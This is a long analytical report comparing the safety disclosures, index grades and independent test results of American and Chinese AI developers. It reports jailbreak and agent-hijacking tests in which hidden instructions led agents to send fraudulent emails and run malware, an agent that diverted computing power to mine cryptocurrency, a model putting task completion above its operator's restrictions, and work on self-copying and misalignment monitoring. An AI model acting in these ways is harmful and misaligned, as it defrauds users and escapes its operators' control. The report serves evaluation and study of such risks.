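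Z.ai can't do that once people have downloaded a model, so the tests it runs before release matter more. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber capabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it used the two-week delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This is some of the best evidence that a Chinese developer has accepted a commercial cost for frontier safety. But two weeks is short, and Z.ai published no threshold, so it is unclear what result would have made it keep the weights private.

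The figure of 2,400 flaws comes from a website that Z.ai launched in August 2026. More than 1,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders. Finding flaws so that the software's owners can fix them is useful safety work. But publishing the number also promotes the models' capabilities, and the number doesn't measure how often GLM-5.3 would refuse to help a criminal.

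### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

DeepSeek's most instructive safety disclosure resulted from peer review at *Nature*, which published the company's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and the journal published their reports alongside DeepSeek's replies. After the reviewers pressed the company on safety, DeepSeek added an account of how it had tested R1 and how the model compared with its rivals.

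DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating was higher with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers, but people who download R1 do not get those filters, so the lower rating applies to them. DeepSeek also acknowledged that open models are easier to trick into giving harmful answers, though it had little commercial reason to disclose either this or the lower rating.

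DeepSeek had test results, or could produce them, and published them when peer reviewers asked. This weakens the idea that Chinese developers don't publish results because they have done no testing or because the authorities forbid it. At the time, none of the most widely used American models had gone through journal peer review.

Peer review would be a poor substitute for a model card, however. R1's weights were released in January 2025, eight months before the paper came out, so the safety results came too late to influence the release. The reviewers could ask for more detail, but they did not repeat the tests. Most of the tests measured whether R1 would answer a harmful request, not how much its answer would help someone carry out an attack. The review covered only R1, and DeepSeek had no obligation to submit its next model.

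### Broader measures of transparency

Comparing a few flagship models leaves out the many products that companies build on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent AI agents. Of the five Chinese developers it covered, only one had a documented safety framework. Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may follow safety policies or standards they have not documented publicly. This is plausible because companies in China routinely submit safety paperwork to the regulator without publishing it.

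METR's list from the same period includes no Chinese companies, so the agent index probably counts a broader range of documents as frameworks. With only five developers, counting one more document raises the share with a framework from zero to a fifth.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a less lopsided picture. It scores developers out of 100 on their disclosures, including those about training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The 2025 edition was the first to include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

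| Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

The six Western developers in the table average 31 and the two Chinese ones 29. DeepSeek scores only three points below OpenAI and more than twice as high as xAI. But safety accounts for only part of the score. A company that releases its weights and describes how it built the model earns points for openness, even if it has never tested whether the model could help with a biological weapon. The index is good evidence that the leading Chinese developers are not unusually secretive in general; their lack of disclosure is more specific to severe risks.

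### Access for outside testers

Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to mention. Their value depends on how much access they get, whether they can publish, and who pays them. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer, for example, may find it hard to publish a damning report about it. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute therefore asked developers to describe each outside evaluator's financial ties to the company, role in its governance, and dependence on it for business.

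Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while two Chinese developers (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and two Western ones (Mistral and xAI) did not. The institute's reviewers singled out OpenAI for the strength and variety of its external testing.

In China, CAICT tests models from several leading developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them as medium risk. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has since added frontier risks to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. CAICT has found some high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of its results. The tests may help the developers fix problems, but the results would be far more useful if CAICT named the models, because customers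 and foreign researchers can't tell which model has which weakness.

Some Chinese experts have the opposite complaint. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong objects that when someone certifies a model as safe, it is often unclear whether the developer assessed it alone. Dong also argues that access for evaluators follows geopolitical camps more than safety records, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. This has some merit, since American companies choose their own testers and have mostly chosen American and British ones. But the criticism of unclear assessments applies at least as well to CAICT's anonymous results.

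Foreign testers can test Chinese models without an invitation from the developer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American government institutes before the weights were released, found the model well behind the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. The test provides little evidence of Moonshot's own safety investment, because governments paid for it. Testers with only customer access would also learn nothing about how the company trains and monitors its model.

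In autumn 2026, two American developers went much further and let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

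A month later, OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks somewhat stronger, because a delay can make a report useless if the model it covers is already on sale.

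These assessors are less independent than the bank examiners they are compared to, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, while both companies agreed to have the assessors. Even so, granting employee-like access takes up staff time and risks embarrassing the companies. No Chinese developer appears to have announced anything comparable, and neither have Meta, xAI or Mistral.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

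Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing the wrong goals) was low. METR examined the argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days after the announcement about its embedded staff.

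METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had ruled out the danger. That reason weakens as models improve and won't apply to a model capable of such harm, though a company with sound tests can run them again on stronger models.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The value of a clean test result depends on how many misaligned models the tests would catch, which the length of a report does not show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the company's tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the tests catch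 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who compared developers using only their published documents would therefore have rated its monitoring too highly, and the same may well be true of other companies whose private evidence nobody has examined.

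Anthropic still discloses more than a developer that publishes no such report. METR could find the gaps because Anthropic had made a specific claim, explained its reasons and let outsiders see material it had kept from the public. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework and did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers have far less to check.

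## Scorecards that grade developers

The AI Safety Index combines research papers, safety frameworks, model cards, test results and survey answers into one score for each developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish little for reviewers to check. This makes it the most convenient evidence on whether Western companies do more for safety than Chinese ones. But it is easy to misread, because a single score doesn't show which evidence the reviewers had or how they weighed it.

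### How the AI Safety Index is made

For the summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers until 3 June 2026. They sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Each indicator covers one practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Average weight of one indicator |
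|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, external testing | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How published policies identify, measure and reduce risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4.2% |
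| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying | 1.7% |

Seven outside experts, most of them professors, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer may weight one indicator far more heavily than the others. The weights in the table are therefore only averages.

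The institute converts the letter grades into points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- and zero for an F. It averages the reviewers' points to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C (2.0) and a C- (1.7) in one domain, the domain score is 2.23, which counts as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. An F covers every score below 0.7, a wider range than any other grade.

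Reviewers apply the same standards to every company, whatever its size or country. Z.ai had a small fraction of OpenAI's research budget but needs the same range of tests to earn the same grade. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much safety work a company can show than of how much priority it gives safety within its budget.

### The summer 2026 grades

| Developer | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
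|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
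| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one full letter grade. But the American scores run from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. That spread covers nearly the whole range of scores given and is almost twice the gap between the national averages.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for the American lead, with an average score of 2.32. The other three Western developers (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies. Money doesn't fully explain this split, because Meta and xAI can also afford far more safety work than any Chinese start-up.

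Of the 56 possible groups of three among the eight American and Chinese developers, only three (5%) have an average as low as the Chinese developers' 0.74. If Mistral is included, ten of the 84 possible groups (12%) do. These percentages are not real probabilities, since nobody picked the companies at random. They suggest that the low Chinese scores reflect more than one unusual company, but also that nine developers are too few to establish a difference between countries.

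Mistral, a European developer, came last despite the EU's AI Act. Reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

### Where the gap is wide and where it nearly disappears

The gap between American and Chinese developers varies greatly by domain. The 2026 edition gives only letter grades for each domain, so the averages below are based on letters converted back into points, with every F counted as zero.

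| Domain | Five American developers | Three Chinese developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

Some of these gaps are probably overstated, because an F can stand for any score up to 0.69. But the exact scores that the Future of Life Institute published in winter 2025 show the same contrast, with gaps of 0.27 in Current Harms, 1.08 in Risk Assessment and 1.49 in Safety Frameworks.

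Risk Assessment grades depend almost entirely on what companies disclose about their testing. Institute staff found no public account of dangerous-capability tests, external testing or rewards for finding flaws at DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the reviewers had nothing to grade. Z.ai had published its GLM-5 model's score on a test of finding software flaws, but the staff did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai had reported it as a measure of skill. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so its F reflects an admitted gap in testing as well as missing documents.

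The leaders got only a C+ in this domain. None of the nine companies reported a controlled experiment on how much the model under review helps people do something dangerous, known as a human uplift trial. None had commissioned an independent check of its safety evaluations either.

Current Harms relies mainly on benchmark results, which researchers can obtain without a developer's help. Z.ai and Alibaba each had the best score on one of the four sets of benchmarks, and both received a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and three steps above Meta.

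The comparison with Meta is weaker than it looks because the institute had no benchmark results for Meta's model, so Meta's D- must come from other evidence. Reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety, including a New Mexico case in which a jury verdict led to $375 million in penalties. xAI's model tied with Google's on three of the four sets and did better on the other, yet xAI got an F and Google a C. This is probably because xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

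Reported harm therefore has a large effect on these grades, and the amount reported depends partly on how many people use a product and whether they can sue. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' suicides. The incidents listed for the Chinese companies are milder. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone, and an experimental Alibaba agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Chinese chatbots may have done less harm, or their users' complaints may be less likely to reach an American institute.

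Chinese law also helps the Chinese companies in this domain, because its labelling rules earn them credit for watermarking. The institute found no watermarking at Anthropic or Mistral. Z.ai and DeepSeek lose credit for releasing their model weights under the indicator on protecting safeguards, but gain credit for it under the one on privacy.

Z.ai and Alibaba could have received their C- grades whether they tested for dangerous capabilities in private or never tested for them at all. The benchmarks largely measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, stays honest and treats people fairly. A company can train its model to do all this without measuring how much the model could help with a biological weapon. The grades are therefore not evidence that Chinese companies test as much as American ones and simply don't publish the results. They do show that a company's failure to publish dangerous-capability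 tests is a poor predictor of how its model behaves on ordinary safety benchmarks.

The indicators that directly reward openness do not explain the overall gap either. Calculated from the letter grades, the gap is 1.13 points across all six domains and 1.09 without Information Sharing. However, reviewers also rely on published documents in the other domains, so dropping Information Sharing removes only part of the effect of disclosure.

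Information Sharing covers matters such as the hidden instructions a chatbot receives, the codes a company has signed and its position on new laws. DeepSeek says little about these and gets a D-, while OpenAI gets a B-. DeepSeek is open about its engineering, however, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives credit for technical detail, put the two companies only three points apart.

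### Changes since summer 2025

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

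The American average hardly changed over the year, going from 1.76 to 1.87 and then to 1.78. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and reporting more tests, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The average for Z.ai and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies in all three editions, more than doubled from 0.50 to 1.07 and then dropped to 0.68.

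DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in six months and then fell by more than half in the next six. The company's safety effort is unlikely to have changed that much. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard included two tests of how well models resist attack, and reviewers singled out DeepSeek for its high failure rates in such testing. The institute dropped both tests from the next edition because it could not repeat them on newer models. In that edition, DeepSeek's Current Harms score rose from 0.85 to 1.67.

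Some of the improvement may have been real. DeepSeek's Risk Assessment score rose from zero to 1.00 over the same months, when *Nature* published the company's safety results for R1. By summer 2026 the institute was grading a newer model, V4, and found no such results for it. DeepSeek was back to an F. If this is the explanation, the R1 results were a one-off rather than an established practice that DeepSeek abandoned.

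The index grew from 33 indicators to 35 and then 37. The latest additions, both in Current Harms, cover safety incidents and military use. In winter 2025, the institute moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing. Reviewers had weighed lobbying heavily and liked Anthropic's record on it, so the move may be one reason Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in that edition. The institute describes its indicators as largely stable, which is fair for most of them, but changes of a few tenths of a point between editions are weak evidence that a company has become more or less careful.

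Changes in letter grades can mislead even more. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which the 2026 edition's results table shows as a drop from C+ to C, although the accompanying text still gives the company a C+.

### Are the grades fair to Chinese developers?

The institute itself raised the strongest doubts about its index. In summer 2025 it called its method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. The index rewarded companies for regulating themselves and sharing information, which the institute considered much less common in Chinese business. It also acknowledged that language barriers might have affected how it assessed documents in other languages.

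The institute responded in its winter 2025 edition by giving reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation and adding Yi Zeng of Beijing-AISI to the panel. The briefing separates binding national laws from local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how each affects companies. The edition praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

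These changes may have helped Chinese companies in winter 2025, but all three Chinese scores fell in summer 2026, even though Zeng and the briefing were both still there. One reviewer also has limited influence. If seven people grade a domain and one of them gives a company a full letter higher than the others would, the company's score in that domain rises by only 0.14. Doing so in every domain would close about a seventh of the gap between the national averages.

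The briefing can also count against Chinese companies. In Risk Assessment, it states that no national law or standard explicitly covers frontier risks, so reviewers have less reason to assume that a company that hasn't published dangerous-capability tests has shown them to the regulator. In Current Harms, by contrast, the briefing lists binding duties on privacy and labelling, so reviewers can credit a company for practices it has not described.

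Reviewers still seem to treat compliance with Chinese law as worth less than voluntary effort. In their recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, they each time note that the company's rating mostly reflects Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership", and they describe its deference to the government on existential risks as "complete passivity". Complying with content rules is not a plan for controlling very advanced AI, but American companies get full credit in the index for frameworks that California law now requires.

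A few indicators favor Western companies for reasons unrelated to how safe their models are. One is whether a company reports to a process set up by the G7, which does not include China. Two others are whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These last two have little effect. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from zero to full marks on both would add about 0.13 to a company's overall score.

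Western norms may account for some of the gap between Chinese developers and the three leaders, but the scores do not show how much. Those norms cannot explain the whole pattern, because xAI and Mistral operate under them and also failed.

#### Companies that did not answer

The four companies that did not return the 2026 survey (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral) average 0.58, and the five that did average 1.83. Every company that returned it scored higher than every company that did not. Meta's score rose when it started answering the survey, and xAI's fell when it stopped.

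Not answering the survey probably lowers a company's score somewhat, because answers fill gaps in the public record. But companies with more safety work to report also have more reason to answer. The Grok images would surely have lowered xAI's score whether or not it had returned the survey. Alibaba, which did not answer, finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai, so not answering cannot have lowered its score very much unless its practices are a good deal better than Z.ai's.

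A developer's answers can even lower its grade. In winter 2025, reviewers praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish uncensored results, and gave it a D+ in Risk Assessment. In 2026, Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no external testing before releasing GLM-5, and its grade fell to an F. Reviewers could only note that DeepSeek had made no public mention of such testing, so Z.ai's honest answer gave them firmer grounds for a low grade.

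The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. This probably favours companies that publish a lot, such as Anthropic, because the index's reviewers had no access to the kind of private evidence that METR later saw.

#### Reviewers' discretion

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of Bs and Ds. Reviewers did disagree about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others thought it relevant that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. The published comments do not explain why Alibaba got a D- in the same domain despite a documented case of retaliation, while Z.ai got an F without one.

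Small differences in the overall score are not meaningful. If one of seven reviewers raises a company's grade by one step in one domain, its overall score rises by about 0.007, so a single reviewer's grade could decide whether Z.ai or Alibaba ranks higher. The gap between either company and Google DeepMind is more than a hundred times larger, and one reviewer could not plausibly close it by changing their mind.

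Some reviewers have strong opinions about the industry. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the results. A panel with this outlook will tend to grade every company harshly, especially in Existential Safety, where six of the nine got an F. It is less clear that the panel would treat Chinese companies worse than American ones. The three leaders scored higher in Existential Safety because of their research and their support for outside researchers, although reviewers found that none of them had an explicit safety strategy.

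### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, runs a separate scorecard that ranks companies' published safety frameworks. The scorecard covers how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds and reduces them, and who in the company is responsible. Under its criteria, a good framework pairs each threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as the share of attempted misuse they must block.

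SaferAI's scorecard covers much less than the index because it rates only the commitments in developers' policies. It is also of little use for comparisons with China, where the leading developers have no published frameworks to rate.

The two scorecards are not independent. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's analysis of the frameworks directly in its Safety Frameworks domain, and attributed the differences in scores to the weights its own reviewers had applied. Since then, the institute has kept SaferAI's indicators but left the scoring to its reviewers. For the 2026 edition, SaferAI also shared the evidence it had gathered, and institute staff consulted it when compiling their own.

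If both scorecards rate Anthropic's framework above xAI's, this shows that two groups of experts read similar evidence in a similar way. That makes a careless or eccentric judgement less likely, but it does not confirm that the shared indicators are the right ones. If a detailed policy hides poor practice, both scorecards will probably rate the company too highly. A disagreement could be more informative, since it would have to come mainly from how the experts weighed the evidence.

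The overlap affects only one of the index's six domains, but the index also shares evidence with other sources. Another project first compiled its list of safety papers, and its reviewers read the same model cards and survey answers as everyone else. A low grade for DeepSeek and a count of zero DeepSeek safety papers are therefore partly the same finding. Benchmark results are the main exception, because researchers can produce them without relying on what a company chooses to publish.

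## Independent tests of released models

Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help and put every model through the same procedure. This is especially useful for Chinese models. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese releases and found safety results published at or before launch for only nine. Developers that do publish results choose their own tests, so their figures are hard to compare. The Center for AI Safety tries to solve this with a dashboard that ranks frontier models on the same six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

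Most outside tests measure a model's refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests it declines, or its resistance to jailbreaks, which are disguised requests and other tricks for getting around those refusals. Tests of AI agents also cover hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and the agent obeys them.

### Tests of American and Chinese models together

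Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, runs the broadest comparison. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025, covering models from 15 developers, and summarised the first results in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen for all four kinds of risk the platform covered: by 17% for chemical weapons, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological weapons and 50% for loss of control.

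The results did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in every area except loss of control. xAI's Grok got sharply worse in that area. Concordia AI also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak on the models. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 points for resistance, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation with no obvious national motive for ranking two American developers first, which makes this finding more persuasive.

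Concordia AI's later results on severe risks are less encouraging. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of the increase.

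Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, ran a smaller comparison in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. They tested five models on standard safety questions, jailbreaks, prompts in 18 languages, and compliance with American, European and Singaporean AI rules or guidelines. Higher scores indicate safer behavior.

| Model | Standard questions | Under attack | 18 languages | Rules and guidelines |
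|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

On standard questions, the three American models average 82 and the two Chinese ones 81. Under jailbreak attacks, the averages are 47 and 32, so the size of the national gap depends on which test an evaluator uses. Grok's figures need some caution, because Ma and colleagues describe it as last or near last on every measure, but its printed score under attack is the second highest. Leaving Grok out barely changes the gap under attack but opens a gap of about nine points on standard questions.

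Ma and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL follows explicit rules well but fails when someone disguises a harmful request. Both Qwen and Gemini scored 47 points lower on these attacks than on the standard questions. Google does not answer to the Chinese regulator, which tests chatbots with a bank of questions, so that testing may not explain Qwen's drop. Qwen also did slightly better than Gemini when the tests included images.

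### The American government's tests

Policy arguments about Chinese models rely heavily on reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models, one of them with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Model | Subjects | Main finding on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, censorship | Much weaker than American models |
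| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | None |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Mixed |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Cyber capability | Did not prevent offensive cyber work |

In its DeepSeek report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software in a simulated environment.

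The filters on American companies' servers probably cannot explain the whole difference, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model that anyone can run without them. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable to a Chinese developer. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, with or without a jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that were not openly malicious but involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2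 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber tasks in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to large companies.

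CAISI is not a neutral party, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and it uses American models in its reports only for comparison. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's methods are more careful than its press releases. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developer's own scores.

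CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers", cites the five reports but overstates their findings by describing Chinese safeguards as consistently weak (CNAS, 2026). Only three of the reports have results on safeguards, and CAISI called the results for GLM-5.2 mixed. None of the five is mainly about MiniMax or Alibaba, the largest of the Chinese developers.

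### Chinese tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its 2025 evaluation covered 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

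The detailed results were poor. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced jailbreaks, and resisted only 53.7% of the time when testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version.

CAICT is a state-affiliated institute with little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models, so its figures are credible evidence of weak safeguards. They do not show that Chinese models are worse than American ones, because CAICT tested no American models. CAICT also did not name the two high-risk models, so readers cannot use the figures to rank the three companies.

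CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in 2026, but *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new scope. In the first results, AI agents that run on users' own devices produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A company whose model passes a content test can still fail a test of its agent's actions, and until recently Chinese regulation mostly concerned content.

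Companies register for CAICT's 2026 tests voluntarily, and those that take part receive certificates. A developer that expects a bad result can stay away, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further in testing for severe risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in February 2026, added experiments on whether agents become less safe as they expand their own memory and tools, and whether models can copy themselves with limited computing resources. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce these risks. This work shows that Chinese institutions can measure severe risks, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba pays for similar tests.

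### Why results disagree

Testers reached very different conclusions about GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. CAISI found it moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. F5, a company that sells security products, gave it 47 points for resistance to manipulation in *Chinese open-weight AI models*, compared with 93 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. SaferAI, the non-profit that also rates safety frameworks, found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

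Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the testers asked. CAISI's 30 cyber requests stated a malicious purpose, which makes them easy to recognise as harmful. A task such as building an attack from a known flaw is harder to judge, because security professionals also do this to test their employers' systems. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks in CAISI's tests either, so CAISI's and SaferAI's results agree on this type of task.

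The testers also scored answers differently. F5 measures how easily an attacker can get harmful or forbidden output. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the output contained, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A model could therefore do badly on F5's index and fairly well on CAISI's measure if attacks succeed but produce vague answers.

F5's scores also vary widely among Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81, 34 points above GLM-5.2 and 12 below Claude Sonnet 5. Two Chinese models can therefore differ more than a Chinese and an American one, so comparisons between the two countries depend on which models are tested.

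The risk area and even the choice of questions within it can change the result. Concordia AI used two sets of harmful biology questions in its first report. It found that 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions in one set, but only 15% of models did so in the other.

#### Model version

DeepSeek's results depend heavily on the version. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek 4.1 in late 2026 and found substantial improvements over earlier versions. The model approached or matched the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. The model still sometimes prioritized finishing a task over its operator's restrictions.

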